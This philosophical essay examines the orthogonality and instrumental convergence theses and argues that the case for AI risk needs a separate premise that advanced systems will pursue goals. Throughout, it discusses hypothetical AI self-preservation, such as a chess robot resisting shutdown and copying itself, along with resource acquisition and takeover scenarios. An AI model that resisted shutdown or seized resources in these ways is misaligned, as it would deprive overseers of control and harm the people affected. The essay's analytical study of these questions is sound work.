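# Orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the premise that intelligent systems pursue goals

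## The two theses and what they say about intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis are claims about how a machine's intelligence relates to its goals. The first is that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goal. The second is that agents with widely different goals will still pursue them in some of the same ways, such as by gathering resources and staying in operation. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave both theses the wording that later writers usually quote. A well-known argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity rests on them. If both are true, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person, have no concern for people, and still have a reason to take what they need to live. In their survey article for philosophers, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini regard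 the debate over each thesis as still open.

### Final and instrumental goals

An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, while its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help with something else. Suppose a woman files a tax return to avoid a fine, and wants to avoid the fine because she is saving for a trip to see her grandchildren. Seeing them is her final goal, and everything before it is instrumental. Her neighbour is saving for a motorbike, and he files a return too. Bostrom also mentions tax returns in this connection, since filing averts trouble that would get in the way of most things people want. An observer can therefore predict that a stranger will file without knowing the stranger's final goals.

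The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people value their own survival both for its own sake and for what it lets them do. On Bostrom's account, an artificial agent need not value its survival for its own sake, but it might still try to survive to achieve its other goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) repeats the standard illustration, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

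### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents an artificial agent. The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly all of these agents are possible. In his words, intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A superintelligent agent, one whose intellect far exceeds any human's, could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, making paperclips, or calculating the decimals of pi.

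Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his narrow definition of "intelligence" as roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". That skill doesn't determine which ends an agent has. He distinguishes intelligence from rationality because some philosophers think rationality requires more. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain due on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but by his definition the man would be highly intelligent if he planned flawlessly around the preference.

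The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, because the goal takes up memory. To count as having a goal, a system may also need to use it in making decisions, which takes processing power. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. More important for any argument about real machines, the thesis is about what is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a note that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, including one that respects human beings. It also does not imply which combinations of intelligence and goals future machines are likely to have.

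One objection from moral philosophy is that a sufficiently intelligent mind might find out what is right and then be moved to do it. David Hume's theory that no belief moves anyone to act without some desire would rule this out, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if Hume is wrong, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs, or it might never acquire beliefs that motivate it in this way. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines a version of the objection that he draws from Olle Häggström. It has three premises: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Philosophers call the third premise moral internalism. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists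 in metaethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, against 45% for its denial.

Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine wrote that killing is wrong but kept turning people into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not made a sincere moral judgement. The reply seems right, because internalism affects how we describe such a machine but gives us no assurance about what it will do.

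Other objections concern likelihood. Dung discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that a generally intelligent system would tend to acquire both. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, calling the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic and arguing that evolved intelligence is bound up with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, and Bostrom accepts something like it. He expects evolved aliens to care about food, injury and offspring, but argues that an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Dung adds some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Engineers can train such a system to excel at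 more or less any reward they choose, such as a video-game score. He leaves open whether this would hold for a system able to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If it did not, the orthogonality thesis could still be true as a claim about what is possible, but be much less useful for predicting what people will build.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom thinks an observer could still predict something about what a superintelligent agent would do, even if almost any goal can go with high intelligence. The observer might know which goal the designers meant to build in and trust their competence, or might know that the machine is a copy of a human brain and expect human motives. Without such knowledge, the observer can reason as with the tax return, from means that serve almost any end. The instrumental convergence thesis generalises that reasoning. It holds that some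 things would raise an agent's chance of success across many different final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom took the underlying idea from earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the claim that these things would be useful and the claim that agents will pursue them need separate support.

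Bostrom names five such means:

- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being there.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present final goals. An agent that now wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if it later stops wanting them.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and better information tend to improve decisions.
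- Technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values.
- Resource acquisition. Matter, energy and space go into almost any project.

All five instrumental goals have exceptions, and Bostrom gives several. An agent may change its final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. A sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after it attaches permanently to a rock, because it then has little need for it. Handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons, since the better technology threatened to make their skills worthless.

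Resource acquisition is the means that leads most directly from an innocent goal to harm. Suppose a superintelligent agent's only final goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as it can. The decimals never run out, so it can always use more computing power, which requires processors, and these take matter and energy. The agent therefore has a reason to acquire another processor whenever that processor would yield more decimals than the agent would forgo by acquiring it. With present technology, acquiring more processors might soon stop being worthwhile. Bostrom expects mature technology to change this, because an agent could open up the resources of other star systems by building a single probe that copies itself.

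In this reasoning, the agent does not value power for its own sake or bear anyone ill will. It regards humans as physical material that could be used for other things, and as a possible threat to itself and its goal. It cooperates with them as long as it expects cooperation to produce the most decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying them, it would change its behavior at once, without any change in its final goal.

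A more modest goal may not remove the problem. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and always picks the option with the highest expected utility, or probability-weighted value. After making the paperclips, it could use more resources to keep checking the count, for ever smaller gains in certainty. The example holds only if extra checking sacrifices nothing the agent cares about and no other option has higher expected utility. Bostrom also concedes that agents without easy ways to expand, or with equally powerful rivals, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources.

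### What each thesis does in the case for risk

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so we cannot assume that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also have the benevolence and humility that people associate with wisdom. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, even a machine with a harmless-looking goal, such as calculating decimals of pi, could act in harmful ways if it were capable enough.

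Neither thesis is enough by itself to predict a catastrophe. In Tarsney's account, the argument also requires that developers will find it hard to be confident, before deployment, that they have given an agent the values they intended, and that a superhuman agent that seeks power would be a catastrophic danger. Bales and colleagues suggest that such an agent might gain power because it has superior skills, because there are very many copies of it, or because people hand over control to it when they find it useful. They expect competition between companies and between governments to weaken caution about deploying it.

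### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Bostrom's notion of intelligence closely resembles one in computer science. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and drew from their common features the definition "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats this definition as a leading candidate.

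Legg and Hutter went on to turn the sentence into mathematics. An agent, written π, sends actions to an environment, written μ, and receives observations and a numerical reward in return. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent collects on average in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence, Υ(π), is a weighted sum of these totals over all the environments of this kind that a computer could simulate:

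Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave a practical test for later work.

The phrase "ability to achieve" can describe a power or its exercise. A pianist has the power to play a sonata even when she is away from the piano, but competition judges score what she plays. Legg and Hutter use both ideas. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they say they want machines to have a "very general and flexible capacity to succeed", which is a power. Their formula, however, measures the exercise of that power, because it counts the reward an agent actually collects. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*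 (2025) accordingly reads the formula as a measure of performance in decision making, though it rejects the extra weight the formula gives to simple environments.

A game that Legg and Hutter use to explain their framework illustrates the difference. In each round, the player guesses whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head wins half the rounds, and a player who guesses at random wins a third. A player who understands the odds but wants to lose always guesses two heads and wins a quarter. She scores below the random guesser in this game, though she knows as much as the best player. Legg and Hutter rank the random agent lowest only after setting aside agents that are "actively trying to perform badly".

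They also consider an agent with no objective, or with no desire to use its intelligence on its surroundings. Such an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", they write, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would make no practical difference. They are interested in intelligence that takes effect when an agent has an objective and actively pursues it. That restriction is reasonable for measuring intelligence but less helpful for predicting how future machines will behave, because it builds the pursuit of a goal into the definition. Bostrom's graph also plots only agents that already have some final goal. Bales and colleagues observe that both theses assume that AI systems will have goals, and Tarsney calls it a matter of debate whether a system with enough cognitive capability must be an agent. A machine might predict and plan with great skill whenever somebody gives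 it a problem, and it is unclear whether it must also be pursuing a goal.

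## The premise missing between the two theses

A machine might plan very well and yet pursue nothing, and the usual argument from the two theses to a prediction about advanced AI leaves this possibility out. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom never explicitly sets out a careful argument for his later conclusion that existential catastrophe would be the default result of creating a superintelligence. Any numbered version is therefore a reconstruction. A short one that stays close to the two theses goes like this:

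1. A system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.
2. For most final goals, certain means would help, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Competent pursuers of those goals therefore tend to seek those means.
3. Therefore, advanced AI systems will tend to seek those means.

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. An argument about air travel fails in the same way. A person of any level of fitness could want to fly to almost any city. A plane ticket would help in reaching most cities, so competent travellers tend to buy tickets. It doesn't follow that very fit people will tend to buy tickets, because many of them may be staying at home.

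The Arbital wiki article *Instrumental convergence* uses plane tickets to make a related point. Passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there, so they don't need a special urge to buy tickets. Similarly, an AI system could gather resources without a separate urge to do so, provided that it chooses its actions for their expected results.

Careful statements of instrumental convergence therefore cover only systems that pursue goals. Bostrom's abstract refers to "agents having any of a wide range of final goals", and *The Veto Variable* (2026) limits the result to "sufficiently capable goal-directed agents". Arbital's rough test for whether a means is convergent has the same limit. The test covers all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could work as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Gathering resources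 is convergent if, for at least 90% of these programs, the best policy anyone could find for getting a high score seems to involve gathering resources. The 90% is a share of goals, and systems without goals are not in the sample, so the test cannot show how common such systems will be.

The argument also needs an agency premise, which is that advanced AI systems will have final goals and will act on them over enough time, and with enough choice of means, for instrumental convergence to apply. Some critics notice this gap but set it aside. Gallow asks why a superintelligent machine couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it. He calls this a fair concern, then grants that the machine has desires so that he can ask what they would lead it to do. Thorstad examines whether agents will pursue everything that would serve their goals, and likewise leaves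 open whether AI systems are well modelled as having goals. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* makes the premise explicit by reducing the case for risk to two steps, that transformative AI systems will be agents and that such agents will seek power. But a system can have some properties of an agent without the others, so it helps to consider the premise in parts.

### Possession, action and breadth

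Possession means that the system has at least one final goal. Philosophers disagree about what this involves, and *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes two of their accounts. For Christian List, an agent needs internal states that represent how things are, other states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. For Daniel Dennett, a system is an agent if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as rational, whatever its internal workings. Either account might serve here, but the argument is meant to predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen in a machine, so a goal is useful to the argument only if knowing it helps to predict what the system will do in new situations.

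Goals can easily be assigned in a way that fails this test. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) recalls that the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. The answer is consistent, but anyone who revises the goal after each surprise can find a goal to fit whatever the machine does, and will not be able to predict what it will do next.

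Action means that the goal guides what the system does. People don't always act on what they want. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished desires from intentions. For example, a man who is avoiding sugar may want a soda without intending to get one. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* suggests that an AI system could similarly have something like beliefs and desires but lack the machinery for forming intentions. Häggström takes an AI's goal to be "what the AI acts towards achieving", so on his definition a system can't have a goal without acting on it. Representing a goal internally is therefore not enough for a system to have one.

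Breadth concerns time and options. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She has a final goal and acts on it, but stopping to improve her mind or hoard resources would delay the milk. Bostrom derives the reason for self-preservation from a goal "that extends some way into the future". *The Veto Variable* states the same condition explicitly, saying that an early shutdown necessarily sets back a goal that requires the agent to keep operating for some time. An agent that will finish its task before anyone would switch it off has no such reason to resist shutdown.

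A system may also have too few options. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, observe that a chess program optimises its play but knows nothing about the rest of the world, or even about the constraints on its own workings. We could say that it wants to win and acts accordingly, but it can only make legal moves, so it will not acquire more processors, however much they would improve its game. Arbital adds that a system will not automatically see computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more with more resources.

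A modest goal does not by itself make a system narrow in this sense. Bostrom's agent could keep checking its 32 paperclips for as long as it had time and spare resources. *Instrumental convergence* makes an exception for an agent that can satisfy its goals with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time, and that is also penalized for having a large impact on the world. Such an agent might take only the minimum it needs. The article adds that engineers would have to build in both features deliberately, and that if they failed, the agent would probably seek resources after all.

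Without the agency premise the argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true for another reason. Arbital describes one way. Suppose programmers give a system more computing power and it does better at its tasks. If training then strengthens whatever behaviour accompanied the improvement, the system could come to acquire computing power out of something like habit, without working out that it would help. Evolution did something similar to people, who are curious even when they have no use for what they learn. A forecast based on such habits would rest on evidence about training, not on what would serve most final goals.

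### Whether the two theses conflict

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that orthogonality concerns final goals, while instrumental convergence concerns instrumental ones. This distinction removes the most obvious apparent conflict between the two theses, which is that orthogonality seems to separate intelligence from goals while convergence seems to predict goals from intelligence. A harder problem remains, because if intelligence is only a skill, it is difficult to see how it could give a machine a reason to do anything.

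The answer depends on the notion of intelligence. A content-neutral notion leaves open which goal a system has, while a goal-free one leaves open whether it has any goal at all. Legg and Hutter's measure is content-neutral, since rewards can come from almost any task, but it is not goal-free, because every agent it scores has the goal of collecting reward. Bostrom's phrase "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning" is goal-free as it stands, since a system can have a skill without using it.

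The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are consistent with each other, but even together they do not establish whether intelligent systems will have final goals. Two hypothetical worlds illustrate this. In the first, every intelligent system that engineers could build would have a final goal, which could be almost anything. In the second, engineers could build all the same systems, but they could also build intelligent systems with no final goal, and they mostly build those. The orthogonality thesis is true in both worlds, because intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in either. Instrumental convergence can also be true in both, since it concerns only systems that pursue goals. But the conclusion that advanced AI systems will tend to seek resources and survival holds only in the first world.

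Writers can overlook this gap. *AGI Safety Literature Review* first states the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which levels of intelligence are compatible with which goals. It then restates the idea in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI): "an AGI will employ its intelligence to achieve its goals". The restatement assumes that the machine has goals and adds that it will act on them. Neither claim follows from the thesis that intelligence is compatible with any goal. Tarsney is more careful, writing that having trained a very capable system "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals", which allows for a system that has none.

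### Whether "no goal" is a point on the axis

Someone might reply that Bostrom's graph already includes systems without goals, because "no goal" is a point on the goal axis. The orthogonality thesis would then imply that a highly intelligent system could have no goal.

Bostrom's text does not support this reading. Müller and Cannon interpret the graph as giving each agent two values, one for its intelligence and one for its goals. Even the strangest system Bostrom considers has a goal. He imagines a mind so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires, but he counts it in favour of the thesis only if someone could build it to be "motivated to pursue any given final goal".

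It is also hard to say where on the axis such a point would be. Complete indifference is a better candidate than the goal of doing nothing, which cannot be the point because a machine that wants to stay idle has a final goal and might defend itself against people who want to put it to work. Gallow represents an agent's desires with a function D that gives each possible world a number, which is higher the better that world would satisfy the agent. If D gives every world the same number, every action has the same expected utility, and the agent has no reason to prefer gathering resources to anything else. Gallow's set of all possible desire functions includes functions like this.

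Yet indifference is a poor description of a skilled planner that lacks goals of its own. A route planner asked for the quickest way to the airport reliably gives a quick route, whereas an agent indifferent between all outcomes could just as well give a slow one. The planner's answers depend on the request, and it need not rank possible worlds to produce them. It seems better to say that such a system has no position on the goal axis, much as a person staying at home has no destination. In that case, the orthogonality thesis neither implies nor rules out that highly intelligent systems without goals are possible.

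### Closing the gap by definition

Müller and Cannon quote a definition from Stuart Russell, on which a thing is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants. Anything intelligent in this sense wants something, so intelligent systems have goals by definition. But this doesn't establish the agency premise for future AI systems, because it leaves open whether they will be intelligent in Russell's sense.

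Suppose a system designs drugs and proves theorems better than any person whenever somebody asks it to, and otherwise does nothing. If it has no goals, Russell's definition does not count it as intelligent, but that classification changes nothing about the system or what it will do next.

If intelligence is instead a capacity, this system is clearly intelligent, and it is much easier to believe that companies will build more like it. But the agency premise then needs separate support, because a system can have a skill without using it for an end of its own. An argument equivocates if it relies on one definition to argue that intelligent systems have goals and on the other to argue that companies will soon build intelligent systems. Müller and Cannon accuse the standard argument of a different equivocation, between general and instrumental intelligence.

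In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about definitions while defending the case for risk. Some philosophers define "intelligence" to include having reasonable ends, so that a paperclip maximiser could not count as intelligent. Yudkowsky replies that this definition would not change how such a machine behaves or how powerful it is. He is right, and the same reply works against anyone who defines intelligence to include pursuing goals, because the definition does not determine whether powerful machines will pursue any.

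Russell's definition wouldn't require a broad range of abilities either. A chess program could do what is likely to achieve what it "wants", in a loose sense of the word, and still be unable to affect anything but the board.

### One planning program used in three ways

Suppose a program takes a target and a description of a situation, and returns the plan it estimates is most likely to reach the target. A charity that wants to deliver 10,000 blankets to a mountain region before winter could use the program in several ways.

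The charity might only ask the program questions, such as which of two routes is more likely to get the trucks through, or how many blankets would arrive if it hired five more drivers. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser relies on questions of the same form, such as how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and he regards them as purely factual. He imagines aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a great many without any special difficulty, though we would not want paperclips for their own sake. The charity's program can likewise answer questions about blankets without wanting anyone to have one, and a rival could ask the same program how to block the road.

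Used like this, the program does not seem to satisfy any part of the agency premise. On a generous reading, it has the final goal of answering accurately and acts on this goal whenever it answers, which satisfies possession and action but not breadth. More computing power might improve its answers, but the program can only return an answer, so it cannot acquire that power.

The charity might instead ask the program for a complete plan and have its staff carry it out. The plan may well include buying more trucks, building up a cash reserve and keeping the program running until spring. These are instrumental goals of the kind Bostrom describes, and they are in the plan because they would help deliver blankets. But the program is not seeking trucks. The people at the charity have the goal and act on it, with months and many options for doing so. The program need not satisfy any of the three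 parts of the premise, all of which are true of the charity.

The staff also care about other things, so if the plan includes taking trucks from a hospital, they can cross that line out. This protection works only if they read the plan before acting on it. If they become so busy that they carry out each instruction as it arrives, the charity and its program together will behave much more like a single agent that cares only about blankets.

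Finally, engineers might connect the program to a bank account and an email address and run it in a loop. It takes a step, checks the result, makes a new plan and continues until the blankets have arrived. The program now satisfies action, since it changes things in the world and looks for another route when a road closes. It also satisfies possession by Dennett's test, at least until the delivery is complete, because people can predict what it will do by supposing that it wants the blankets delivered. On List's account, the stored target is a plausible candidate for a state that encodes how the system would like things to be. The target may be only a setting, and the real goal may belong to the charity, but that would not make the system's behaviour any harder to predict. If the loop keeps the target fixed and works around obstacles, it will look for useful means just as an agent with its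 own goal would.

Whether the loop has breadth depends on the job. Extra resources and staying switched on are of little use to it if it has one afternoon, one supplier and a fixed budget, but both are useful if it is instructed to keep the whole region supplied indefinitely and can borrow money, hire drivers and rent computers.

The program plans equally well in each case. Even an exact measurement of that skill would not show whether the program has a goal, acts on it, or has the time and options to pursue it widely. In this example, these depend on what the charity asks for and what the engineers connect to the program.

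### What is possible and what is likely

The agency premise concerns whether an AI system will have a final goal. The case for risk also needs some idea of which final goals real systems *will* have, and the argument leaves this out. Its first premise is only that a system of any level of intelligence *could* have almost any final goal.

It may be possible to pair high intelligence with almost any goal even though the goals that developers actually produce fall within a narrow range. Similarly, a four-digit combination lock can take any of 10,000 codes, but a thief learns very little from this about the code on a particular lock, because owners choose their codes and many choose a birthday. The word "orthogonal" can obscure this distinction because people also use it to mean "uncorrelated". They can then easily move from the claim that almost any pairing is possible to the much stronger claim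 that we can learn nothing about a system's goals from its intelligence. The first claim doesn't support the second. Nor does it show that developers are in effect drawing goals at random from an enormous range of which only a tiny part is safe for people, which would make a harmful goal almost certain.

Yudkowsky's arguments for the orthogonality thesis show that it implies little about likelihood. He reads it as the claim that "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given goal. One of his arguments is that the range of possible minds is vast. If specifying a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that at least one of them has a certain property has that many chances to be true. He acknowledges that this argument would work equally well for any property. It therefore supports the possibility of a superintelligence devoted to human welfare,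 or of one with no goals, as much as the possibility of a paperclip maximiser.

He also says that a particular design may not be compatible with every goal. The goals of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design, can only be direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would not be easy to give it the goal of creating huge diamonds. If every company used designs with such limits, the goals of real systems would be much less varied than the thesis allows.

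Whether a level of intelligence is compatible with a final goal may also depend on the environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) reads Bostrom's phrase "more or less" as a sign that he is describing what we should typically expect to be possible. On a strong version of the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment, while on a weak version each such pair need only be compatible in at least one environment. The paper claims counterexamples only to the strong version. The weak version is easier to defend, but it is even less informative about the machines that people will build, because those machines will operate in one particular world.

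Bostrom does make a claim about likelihood when he writes that it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. His claim would be a reason for concern if true, but it has to be supported by facts about engineering. It would also mean that some goals are more likely than others, so developers are not drawing goals at random. Gallow mentions, on the other side, that a machine trained for a particular task may be more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to acquire any one of the countless other desires it could have. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both suggestions, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

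Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can reply that they never meant it as a forecast. Yudkowsky says that it has no bearing on whether an AI researcher would want to build a machine that makes paperclips. He directs it against people who think that every AI must end up with the same values. Some of them think that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life. Others think that any AI would end up caring only about its own survival. He wants to establish against both groups that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that if people try and fail, the machine will not decide to be nice instead. Arbital similarly describes instrumental convergence as a claim about the range of possible designs, not a prediction about any particular laboratory.

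This reply answers critics who treat the thesis as a claim about what is realistic, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* does. A defender can accept that intelligence and sensible values usually go together and still hold that some possible machine has one without the other. The reply also gives a good reason not to trust that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind. But it does not establish how great the danger is, because the orthogonality thesis would be true whether the chance that a superintelligence would have a harmful goal was one in a thousand or nine in ten.

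## How the main versions of the argument supply the premise

The orthogonality thesis does not predict what advanced AI systems will do, so anyone who makes such a prediction needs another source for the agency premise. The best-known versions of the argument differ in how they supply it. In the oldest, it is part of the definition of artificial intelligence. More recent authors state it as a claim about future machines and give reasons to believe it, although the older practice has not entirely disappeared.

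### Goals by definition

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in a conference volume in 2008) contains the idea that Bostrom later turned into the instrumental convergence thesis. Omohundro claims in the abstract that a number of drives "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, and his examples include self-protection and acquiring resources. But the first argument he announces in the abstract is about "goal-seeking systems", and he does not explain there why systems of any design would seek goals.

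Omohundro (2008) supplies the premise by defining an "artificial intelligence" as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Under this definition, every AI has goals and acts on them, whatever its design. The goals need not be broad, since a system might try to accomplish something small and quick. Omohundro holds that his arguments apply to several designs, including neural networks, genetic algorithms, expert systems and theorem provers, if they are powerful enough.

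Theorem provers are a hard case for this claim. A theorem prover is a program that takes axioms and a conjecture and applies rules of inference until it derives the conjecture or runs out of time. If deriving formulas does not count as acting in the world, the program is not an artificial intelligence in Omohundro's sense, and his argument does not apply to it. Making it a thousand times faster would not change this, because speed is not part of the definition.

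We could instead say, more generously, that the program is trying to find a proof and that printing one is an action. Then it meets the definition, but the drives do not follow. The program selects among inference steps, and no inference step would get it more memory or stop the mathematician from switching it off. Its axioms are about prime numbers and don't include the fact that it is a program running on a machine. A faster version would find longer proofs by taking more steps of the same kind.

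Bales and colleagues use an example that looks similar. They imagine an AI system with the goal of proving theorems, which could spend money on research assistants or computing infrastructure. This system has a reason to want money, can hire people and rent computers, and understands that doing so would help. An ordinary theorem prover has none of these features, even if it proves theorems just as well.

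Omohundro is right about theorem provers if he means only that engineers can build goal-seeking systems out of them. For example, engineers could use a theorem prover to prove that a certain series of movements leads to a certain result, and then have a robot make those movements. They can build goal-seeking systems out of neural networks too, so no design on the list rules out goals. But this is a much weaker claim than that powerful systems of every design will have goals.

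Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, uses a more demanding definition, in which an intelligent system takes the actions in the world "most likely to accomplish" its goal. His example is a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off, because it plays no chess while it is off, and would break into other machines to copy itself. A machine that considered every action open to it and took whichever led to the most chess might well do these things, but ordinary chess programs consider only moves on the board.

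Omohundro also argues that a self-improving system will come to behave as if it maximised expected utility, because otherwise it would be open to exploitation. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, you will drive in circles and waste time and energy. A machine that examined its own workings would find such weaknesses and try to remove them. However, he defines exploitation as a loss of resources without compensating benefit, as judged by the system's own values. The argument therefore starts from a system that already prefers some outcomes to others. It may explain why such a system would make its preferences consistent, but it does not show that a system without such preferences, like a theorem prover, would acquire them.

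*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) is about "a rational system" that maximises expected utility. This is more precise, but it still presupposes that the system has something to maximise. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a critical post on a Utrecht University project's blog, takes the original paper to claim that existing kinds of AI are goal-seeking systems. That is a fair reading of the 2008 definition, which sets no minimum level of ability, but Omohundro predicts the drives only in sufficiently powerful systems.

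### From a capacity to agents

In 2012, Bostrom defined intelligence as a capacity for instrumental reasoning, a definition that doesn't require a system to have goals. He adds that an intelligent search for good plans "can be performed in the service of any goal", so the goal could be a user's.

In the next sentence he introduces his graph, whose points "represent intelligent agents of different paired specifications". Here he switches from describing a capacity to describing agents, each with a goal. Both theses are also about agents, "possible agents" in the first and "many intelligent agents" in the second.

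Bostrom is open about the fact that he is discussing agents. The paper's subtitle refers to "advanced artificial agents", and its abstract begins with the relation between intelligence and motivation in such agents. He can reasonably presuppose that agents have goals. The difficulty comes in the concluding section, where he warns about what "a superintelligence" might value and do. That word identifies a machine by its intelligence, so a reader who remembers his definition of intelligence will take the warning to cover any machine with an enormous capacity for instrumental reasoning, but his arguments cover only those that are agents.

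Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would really serve its goals, and so to act on it. His method of prediction therefore becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent. But it does not follow that greater intelligence makes a system more likely to be an agent.

He comes closest to discussing possession of goals when he says that an agent may have to use a goal in its decisions to count as having it. But he is discussing the limits of simple systems there, and does not ask whether a highly capable system might have no goals. The paper therefore assumes the agency premise without arguing for it or including it in the definition of AI.

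### Tools that search for plans

Others were already proposing advanced AI without goals. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky suggested that a very capable system could work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and displays it for the user to follow or ignore. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes him as saying that such a system "has no motivations and no driving utility function of any kind".

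Bostrom considers this proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter that sorts possible systems into four "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. A sovereign pursues broad aims without waiting for commands. A tool is "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", according to the definition quoted in *Superintelligence 16*, part of an online reading group's discussion of the book. The castes overlap, since an oracle could be a tool or a rational agent that can act only by answering questions, according to *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group.

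The word "designed" matters in Bostrom's definition of a tool because it refers to what the engineers set out to build. A system could therefore be a tool in this sense and still behave like an agent, which Bostrom thinks might happen. According to *From Superintelligence*, a set of reader's notes on the book, his reason is that a tool with very advanced abilities would need powerful internal search and planning processes, and these might produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended or had prepared safeguards for.

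Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cites the book in suggesting that even a system that only makes predictions or provides information might do better if it planned which data to gather, what to pay attention to and which lines of reasoning to follow. Suppose a hospital asks a program which of 200 compounds is most likely to cure an infection. A simple program scores each compound with a fixed formula. A more sophisticated one decides which papers to read and which simulations to run, and changes its plan when a simulation fails. It is choosing actions to achieve a result, at least until the answer is ready. If it can also rent computers and estimates that more of them would improve the answer, the same planning could lead it to acquire resources.

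A search can be powerful without becoming agent-like. One participant in *Superintelligence 16* takes Bostrom to mean that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, but this is too simple. Another participant gives the example of a general-purpose constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. Its user can pause it at any point and predict exactly what it will do next, though not what it will eventually find, and the participant is confident that no agent will emerge along the way. Such a solver uses a fixed method to search through possible answers, not through ways of conducting the search, so it cannot discover that more computers would help.

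Bostrom's warning is more plausible for systems that plan their own work. The participant with the constraint solver suspects that a search could generate agents internally only if it is hard to inspect, as searches using neural networks are. This exception is large because companies build their most capable systems from neural networks.

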